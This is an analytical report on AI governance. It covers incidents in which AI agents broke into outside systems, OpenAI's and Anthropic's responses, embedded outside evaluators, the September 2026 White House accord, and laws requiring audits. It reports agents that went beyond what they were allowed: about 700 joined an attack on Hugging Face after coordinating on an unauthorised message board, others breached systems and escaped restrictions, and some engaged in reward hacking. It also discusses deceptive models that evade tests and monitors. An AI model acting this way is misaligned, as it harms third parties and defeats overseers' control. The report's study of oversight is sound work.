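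OpenAI's Astra pause comes closest to keeping an earlier promise. Its April 2025 framework calls for halting further development at the Critical level until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused when it couldn't rule out that level, which was more cautious than its reading of the same framework in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. The framework also requires adequate safeguards before release, which gives some support to shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic had no duty to pause, because its current policy requires a delay only in two situations involving competitors, and neither covers a breach during testing.

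No authority appears to have ordered any of these actions, but events forced several of them. Even a careless company might have paused after the Hugging Face attack, and the pauses were short. The shelved release is better evidence of restraint, since OpenAI gave up a product over a problem that outsiders had not found. It is also the only one of these actions that an ordinary customer could confirm. By early December, Gray Swan had tested a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, and it had the lowest rate of reward hacking in Gray Swan's results. That is consistent with OpenAI having used the extra time to fix something, but the test doesn't measure whether a model does only what it is authorized to do.

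Outsiders have almost no way to verify a training pause. They cannot see which runs OpenAI stopped in August, or whether staff moved the chips to other work that would have happened anyway.

According to Information Age, OpenAI said in the week before the Sydney hearing that it was spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of records for past incidents. At that rate, it would spend roughly $180 million a year, less than half a percent of its annualised revenue in August. Kwon told the inquiry that alignment work now uses a "low double-digit percentage" of the company's computing power, a substantial increase.

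Kwon's figure could mean that OpenAI is keeping its 2023 computing pledge, at least this year. If the company's total computing power has at least doubled since July 2023, a tenth of it today is at least as much as a fifth of what it had then. But Kwon's phrase may include work on current products, which the pledge did not cover, and he said nothing about the years in between.

### What METR and Redwood added

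OpenAI gave two non-profit research groups, METR and Redwood Research, access to examine how its models behaved in the Hugging Face attack. The groups published their findings on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's report.

METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. It judged that the agents were mainly trying to work out how the test would score them, whereas Fortune had reported in July that they were looking for the answers. The correction is modest, but it concerns why the agents acted as they did, and readers would not want to rely on the developer alone for that. It also shows that outside investigators could reach their own conclusion from OpenAI's records.

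The outside investigators depended on OpenAI for records, and the company invited them in after the harm was done. They studied one incident, chosen because it was already famous. No comparable outside report covers the Medicare breach, and the facts about it came from the government and OpenAI.

### Did the frameworks fail?

Safety frameworks mostly govern which models a company may release and with what safeguards, but the agents that entered outside systems did their damage before release, during tests and training that lacked some of the usual safeguards. OpenAI said in July that it had seen unwanted behaviour in an internal model that its deployment tests had not caught, according to Mowshowitz. In August it called for a broader approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework", in a statement Mowshowitz also quotes. When a monitoring tool did flag a problem on 27 June,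 people decided to carry on. In four of the seven cases, the public heard first from someone other than the company.

Defenders of OpenAI can cite the same facts. No law required the company to search its old records or write to Services Australia, whose staff had noticed nothing for 83 days. By October it had informed more than 100 organisations of incidents. Its technical report includes the on-call staff's decision not to stop the test, which a company trying to hide its failures would have left out. Mediafax's *Compania OpenAI și-a cerut scuze public* reports that even Albanese called OpenAI constructive and open after its apology. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had found no cases involving the country's government websites, but how reassuring that is depends on how thoroughly it searched.

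OpenAI behaved better than it had to, as its defenders say, but much of what it did well was not in any framework. It improvised the review of old runs, the invitation to METR and Redwood, and most of the pauses after the attack. The record is therefore better evidence that OpenAI can respond to a crisis than that its written commitments work. Outsiders can't rely on OpenAI to improvise the same steps next time, as they could if it had committed to them in writing.

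Disclosure has also carried legal risk, as California's lawsuit draws on OpenAI's own admissions about losing control of its agents. A rival could reasonably conclude that it is safer to find fewer incidents. To reduce this incentive, Australia's review gives companies that report promptly some protection from penalties.

Later incidents could show which reading is closer to the truth. Under a rule OpenAI adopted in August, responders are expected to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The agent that got past its restrictions on 20 September may have been an early test of this rule. If logs show that staff stopped the run within that time, that would be good evidence that the new system works. A gap of several hours would suggest that OpenAI was still responding as it had in June.

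OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. METR or another outside group could check this by running the monitoring on the old records.

OpenAI has informed 100 or more organisations of incidents. Without naming them, it could publish the dates when each incident happened, when staff discovered it, and when it told the organisation. If the delays have fallen from weeks to days since Kwon's promise in October, the company has changed its disclosure practice. The same dates from Anthropic, Google and Meta would fill most of the blanks in the table of cases.

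Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*, in Czech, notes that companies currently decide for themselves whether to disclose such incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a law requiring them to report breaches by their agents. The government plans to introduce one in 2027, with a new regulator that could evaluate models and impose penalties. The length of the reporting period is still undecided. UA.News, citing the *Guardian*, reports that the review asked ministers to consider mandatory reporting.

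## Outside evaluators and the White House accord of September 2026

METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days inside OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack, but spent six. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on their third visit, after pointing out gaps in the data, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Two promises from September 2026 could make such access routine. On 12 September Anthropic pledged to allow embedded evaluators, and OpenAI soon said it would do the same. On 29 September six companies signed an accord at the White House that includes outside audits.

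### Anthropic and Accenture

Dario Amodei, who made Anthropic's pledge, said evaluators should have the right to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Six days later, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) named Anthropic's first evaluator. Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, will lead the work, which includes attacking models to find their flaws and testing their safeguards. Anthropic promised access "comparable to an employee's", so that evaluators could watch models in training, follow decisions about them and talk to staff. Evaluators could also verify that Anthropic was keeping its safety commitments, whereas nobody outside OpenAI could verify that it was keeping its 2023 computing pledge.

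Anthropic is paying for Accenture's work. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic cited the urgency of the task and said long-term funding "should come from pooled or government sources". Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, but it is unclear how much of this will be spent on examining Anthropic. Anthropic says the money is for building capacity in embedded evaluation, while Accenture described it in a press release as an investment in "building AI safely", which could include much besides evaluation.

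Accenture also makes money from Claude. Nine months before naming Accenture as its evaluator, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with the consultancy and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. On the day Anthropic named Accenture, more than 100 AI researchers signed a public letter on what would make embedded evaluators "meaningfully independent". One of their minimum conditions is that an evaluator has no other significant commercial business with the company it assesses. Accenture does not appear to meet this condition, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out the conflict.

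In Accenture's defence, it has annual revenue of about $70 billion and could probably afford to lose Anthropic as a partner, which might be much harder for a small evaluator with one large client. The arrangement also isn't exclusive. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership* reported in September that Anthropic said it would announce other evaluators within weeks. Anthropic was also in talks with METR about a role that METR would fund itself.

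METR already had some access to Anthropic. In March 2026 one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring agents and found several new vulnerabilities. By 5 November METR had reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August Risk Report. These were separate projects and did not give METR a continuing presence inside the company, but they show that Anthropic lets outsiders publish unwelcome findings.

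It is less clear that Faculty will be able to do so. Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. If Faculty, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, counts as a new firm, it would need Anthropic's permission to publish, contrary to what Amodei had promised less than a month earlier.

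### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its pilot on 16 November. It had said since September that assessors should have "editorial independence", and Sam Altman had promised them "employee-like access".

| Assessor | What it will examine | Known limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models work covertly against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; OpenAI selects which staff they can talk to |
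| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward; a second study, of monitoring, is agreed in outline | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Six weeks on site; OpenAI approves the models, documents and researchers in advance |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

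The access is deeper than outside testers usually get. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, it can include source code, training data, monitoring systems and copies of a model saved during training. Previously, OpenAI mostly gave outside groups an early version of a model shortly before release. Apollo Research (2026) had argued in May that this was no longer enough, because a deceptive model that recognises a test could behave well until its release. Evaluators who can inspect the model and its training have evidence beyond how it behaves in tests.

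Most employees can talk to a colleague without permission, but if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. None of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages, according to Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other employees.

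A company that chooses the interviewees can keep an assessor from learning about a problem. Suppose 10 of 100 engineers know that their team ignored a serious alert. An assessor who picks 10 engineers at random has about a two-in-three chance of interviewing at least one who knows, but no chance if the company picks them and wants to hide the episode.

The engineers also have to be willing to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive company information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak, and an assessor can't easily correct for that.

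The publication terms are fairly good, at least for Apollo, which plans two public reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such permissions "meta-transparency" rights and treats them as essential to the project. They make it much harder for OpenAI to present a restricted review as a complete one, though readers still don't see the missing evidence.

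Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also sets out the conditions its staff will work under. Goodfire's role is less like an audit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks it looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, an offer Goodfire reportedly declined. Better tools for looking inside models would help OpenAI's safety staff, but the public can't count Goodfire's work as an outside check.

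Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate, approves the members of the research teams in many cases, and gives each assessor different terms. Mowshowitz is more positive. He calls the partners credible and the investigations valuable, and points out that nobody forced OpenAI to do this, but he agrees that the pilot falls short of Altman's pledge. Both views can be right, because OpenAI has let in serious critics but has not given them what Altman said it would.

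Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has announced that an evaluator can halt a training run or block a release.

### The White House accord

The accord's formal title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". President Trump signed it with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic and xAI and with Greg Brockman of OpenAI, according to Yeni Safak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. It runs to one page. Each company agreed to four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes at length:

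1. Internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and that keep models from hacking or entering outside systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls are working and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

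The first point addresses the kind of failure behind the summer's incidents. It applies during training, whereas the voluntary White House commitments of 2023 mostly covered new models and their release. The 2026 accord also makes a board committee responsible for the auditor's findings, which would make it harder for directors to claim they had not been told.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump calls it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The FTC could still bring a deception case against a signatory that falsely told its customers an independent auditor had checked its controls. But a signatory would break no law by never hiring an auditor and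 keeping quiet about it.

The third point is also weaker than it sounds, because an auditor who checks whether controls are operating as intended is measuring them against the company's own intentions. If a company intends its monitoring to catch half of all escape attempts, and it does, the control is operating as intended. An ISO/IEC 42001 audit has the same gap. The accord also doesn't name a common auditor or test method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, though the companies agreed to meet regularly to establish standards.

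It is also unclear how independent the board committee would be at a company that one person controls. Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta, so he can replace any director, and Elon Musk has similar power over SpaceX, which owns xAI. For financial audits, American stock exchanges require a committee of independent directors to hire the auditor, set its fee and oversee its work. Under the accord, the committee need only receive the auditor's reports and make sure the company acts on them.

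The clearest step since September is OpenAI's pilot, which the company says supports its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz finds that plausible but is troubled that OpenAI cited the accord rather than Altman's earlier pledge. The accord commits companies to far less, so a company judged by the accord can report success while abandoning the pledge. Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture came 11 days before the signing and might satisfy the same point of the accord, but the accord doesn't specify how companies should conduct the reviews.

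### Scoring the two commitments

A company can undermine an outside check in at least six ways. It can choose a friendly assessor, make the assessor depend on its money, hide relevant evidence, set an easy standard, suppress the report, or read the report and change nothing. In the table, 0 means that the company decides or the terms don't cover the issue, 1 means that the assessor has some protection, and 2 means that the company cannot interfere. The scores are rough judgements based on the terms known so far.

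| | Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | Embedded evaluators at OpenAI | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of assessor | 0: Anthropic chose a business partner | 0: OpenAI chose all four | 0: each company chooses |
| Payment | 0: Anthropic pays Accenture | 1: METR takes no company money; the rest is unclear | 0: silent |
| Access | 1: like an employee's, with details unsettled | 1: deep, but selective | 0: silent |
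| Criteria | 1: evaluators it already knows set their own | 1: METR sets priorities within one training run | 0: whatever the company intended |
| Right to publish | 1: free for known evaluators, subject to approval for new ones | 1: OpenAI can redact, but assessors can say so | 0: reports go to the board |
| Consequences | 0: no power to stop anything | 0: no power to stop anything | 1: a board committee must see that problems are fixed |
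| Total out of 12 | 3 | 4 | 1 |

A difference of one point between Anthropic and OpenAI means very little, especially since OpenAI's terms are better documented. The accord's single point is more interesting because it is in the only row where the accord scores higher than the embedded evaluators. Because both companies signed the accord, they could have their evaluators report directly to the board committee, and they could publish the committee's response. This would take almost no effort to arrange and would give the evaluators' findings some influence.

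Payment is probably the easiest of the six to fix. A levy on all frontier developers, paid into a common fund that assigns evaluators, would closely resemble the arrangement that made pollution auditors in Gujarat more truthful. Anthropic says it wants pooled funding eventually. Access is harder to fix, because an evaluator often can't know what to ask for until it has seen what is there. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem more widely, with outside evaluators often receiving limited access, limited information and little time.

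### Levels of assurance

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) has proposed a scale to help readers compare companies' claims of an independent audit, which could mean a week testing a finished model or a year reading internal records. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, launched the institute in January 2026. Its founding paper, *Frontier AI Auditing*, had 47 co-authors and defined four AI Assurance Levels, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). At the lowest level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. At the highest, they continuously verify a company's claims, using methods that should work even if the company is trying to deceive them.

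Suppose a developer claims that its staff stop a training run whenever they can't explain a serious alert within 30 minutes. The details below illustrate how the levels might apply to that claim and are not AVERI's own wording.

| Level | What the auditor might do | Could detect | Could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Spend two weeks on one system, using logs that the company supplies | Alerts in those logs that staff ignored | Alerts that the company left out |
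| 2 | Spend several months, choose which records to see and interview staff | Missing alerts, if the records or the staff contradict the logs | A rule that staff drop once the auditor leaves |
| 3 | Return throughout the year and copy records straight from the monitoring system | A rule that staff follow only during audits | Logs that insiders falsify at the source |
| 4 | Watch continuously, with tamper-resistant records of how the company uses its chips | Falsified logs or a hidden training run | Dangerous behaviour that no monitor recognises |

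METR and Redwood's six days at OpenAI look like level 1 in this illustration, even though the researchers were unusually expert. Apollo's four months would fall a little short of level 2, because OpenAI chooses the interviewees. No level covers a danger that nobody knows how to test for. A company with a level 4 audit could prove beyond doubt that it followed its rule about alerts, even if that rule was weak.

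The scale would make advertising more honest. "Independently audited" would be a poor description of a level 1 review, and a customer who saw the level could ask why the company had not gone beyond level 1.

### Audits required by law

Illinois has gone further than any other American state in requiring outside audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. From 1 January 2028, the law requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission an independent compliance audit every year and publish a summary. AVERI endorsed the bill.

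The Illinois law requires companies to have an audit, which neither September commitment does, but the company still hires the auditor. Where the rules come from the company's own safety framework, weak rules also make for a weak audit. SB 53 has the same problem with weak rules but requires no audit, so the Illinois law at least adds an auditor to check compliance. The FRONTIER Act in Congress could undo the audit requirement before the first audit takes place.

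California's SB 813, as state senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would let the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI developers. A certified developer would gain a defence against some lawsuits over injuries or damage that its models caused. AB 1405, another California bill from 2025, addresses who checks the auditors, which the companies' own arrangements leave unsettled. As drafted, it would require AI auditors to register with the state and give people a place to report auditors' misconduct.

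In Europe, companies that sign the code of practice for general-purpose AI must give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time. But Charnock and colleagues observe that the code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice. The code therefore leaves room for OpenAI and Apollo to disagree about whether appropriate access includes Slack.

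Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have also discussed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers. FINRA is a private organisation funded by its members, but the law requires nearly all brokers who deal with the public to belong to it. It can fine them or expel them from the business, and the SEC oversees it and approves most of its rules. The comparison can therefore make self-regulation sound better tested than it is. An AI body that copied the private funding without the legal powers would be closer to Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, in its early years. An AI body with compulsory membership, backed by a government agency, could write common test standards faster than a legislature and update them as the technology changed.

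### Objections to outside checks

Financial auditing is the obvious precedent for the worry that companies will capture their auditors. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million for other work there. It approved accounts that hid enormous debts, and both firms collapsed. Congress responded in 2002 by banning auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit and by creating a public board to inspect the auditors. American rules also stop a firm from auditing the accounts of a company with which it has a joint business. An arrangement like Accenture's with Anthropic would almost certainly be illegal if Accenture were checking the accounts instead of the models. (Accenture was once Andersen's consulting arm, but it had separated before Enron fell.)

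AI companies can capture an evaluator without paying it. METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives, and it raised commitments of around $71 million from others in the six months to August. Yet METR and Redwood acknowledged that worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the Hugging Face report. They said that OpenAI's feedback had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence, a public benefit corporation, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". Evaluators would have less reason to be tactful if they had a legal right to return.

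Critics including David Sacks question METR's independence because it has ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. The field is so small that nearly everyone qualified to examine a frontier model has worked with, or been funded by, someone with an interest in the result. It would help if evaluators disclosed conflicts and had to wait before joining a company they have assessed. OpenAI includes both measures in its protocols for the pilot.

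The shortage of people is harder to fix. In the Hugging Face case, the investigators had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". The methods are also immature. Alex Mallen of Redwood told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is hard to make test results informative outside the test setting. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, called testing systems with several agents "a mess".

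Money could bring in more people, and Accenture has about 799,000, though few are likely to specialize in this work. A legal requirement would give others a reason to train, since Illinois's audits will create steady demand. A shortage of experts is a weaker objection to checking a company's conduct than to testing its models. Finding out whether a model is deceiving its developer takes rare skill, but an ordinary auditor with access to the records could establish how long a company took to report a breach, or what share of its computing power went to safety research.

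Companies have legitimate reasons for secrecy. Evaluators who move between rivals could carry valuable methods with them, and small non-profits may be easier to hack than the companies they assess. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Reuters reports that the precautions under discussion include having company staff watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. But employees will be less frank with evaluators when a colleague is watching, and exclusive contracts would divide an already tiny pool of experts among the companies. Having evaluators work on secure premises, with a right to disclose any redactions, protects secrets with less harm to the evaluation.

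People who want more audits disagree about liability shields, such as the defence in the original SB 813. Supporters see them as a reward for accepting strict outside standards that a company could otherwise refuse. But a shield could also attract companies that would never have sought an audit to show they were careful. In the earlier example of signalling, a careless company stayed away because it would have had to spend 15 to pass an audit that would gain it 10. If passing also protected it from lawsuits worth another 10, it would gain 20 and seek the audit. People harmed by a dangerous model would then find it harder to win in court because of a certificate that nobody had yet shown to predict safety.

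Evaluators need legal protection of their own. Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024) describes a 2024 workshop where researchers called for safe harbours for people who test AI systems without working for the developer. Software security already has some protections of this kind. Testers who are safe from lawsuits can look for flaws without an invitation, so a company can't limit their questions by choosing whom to invite.
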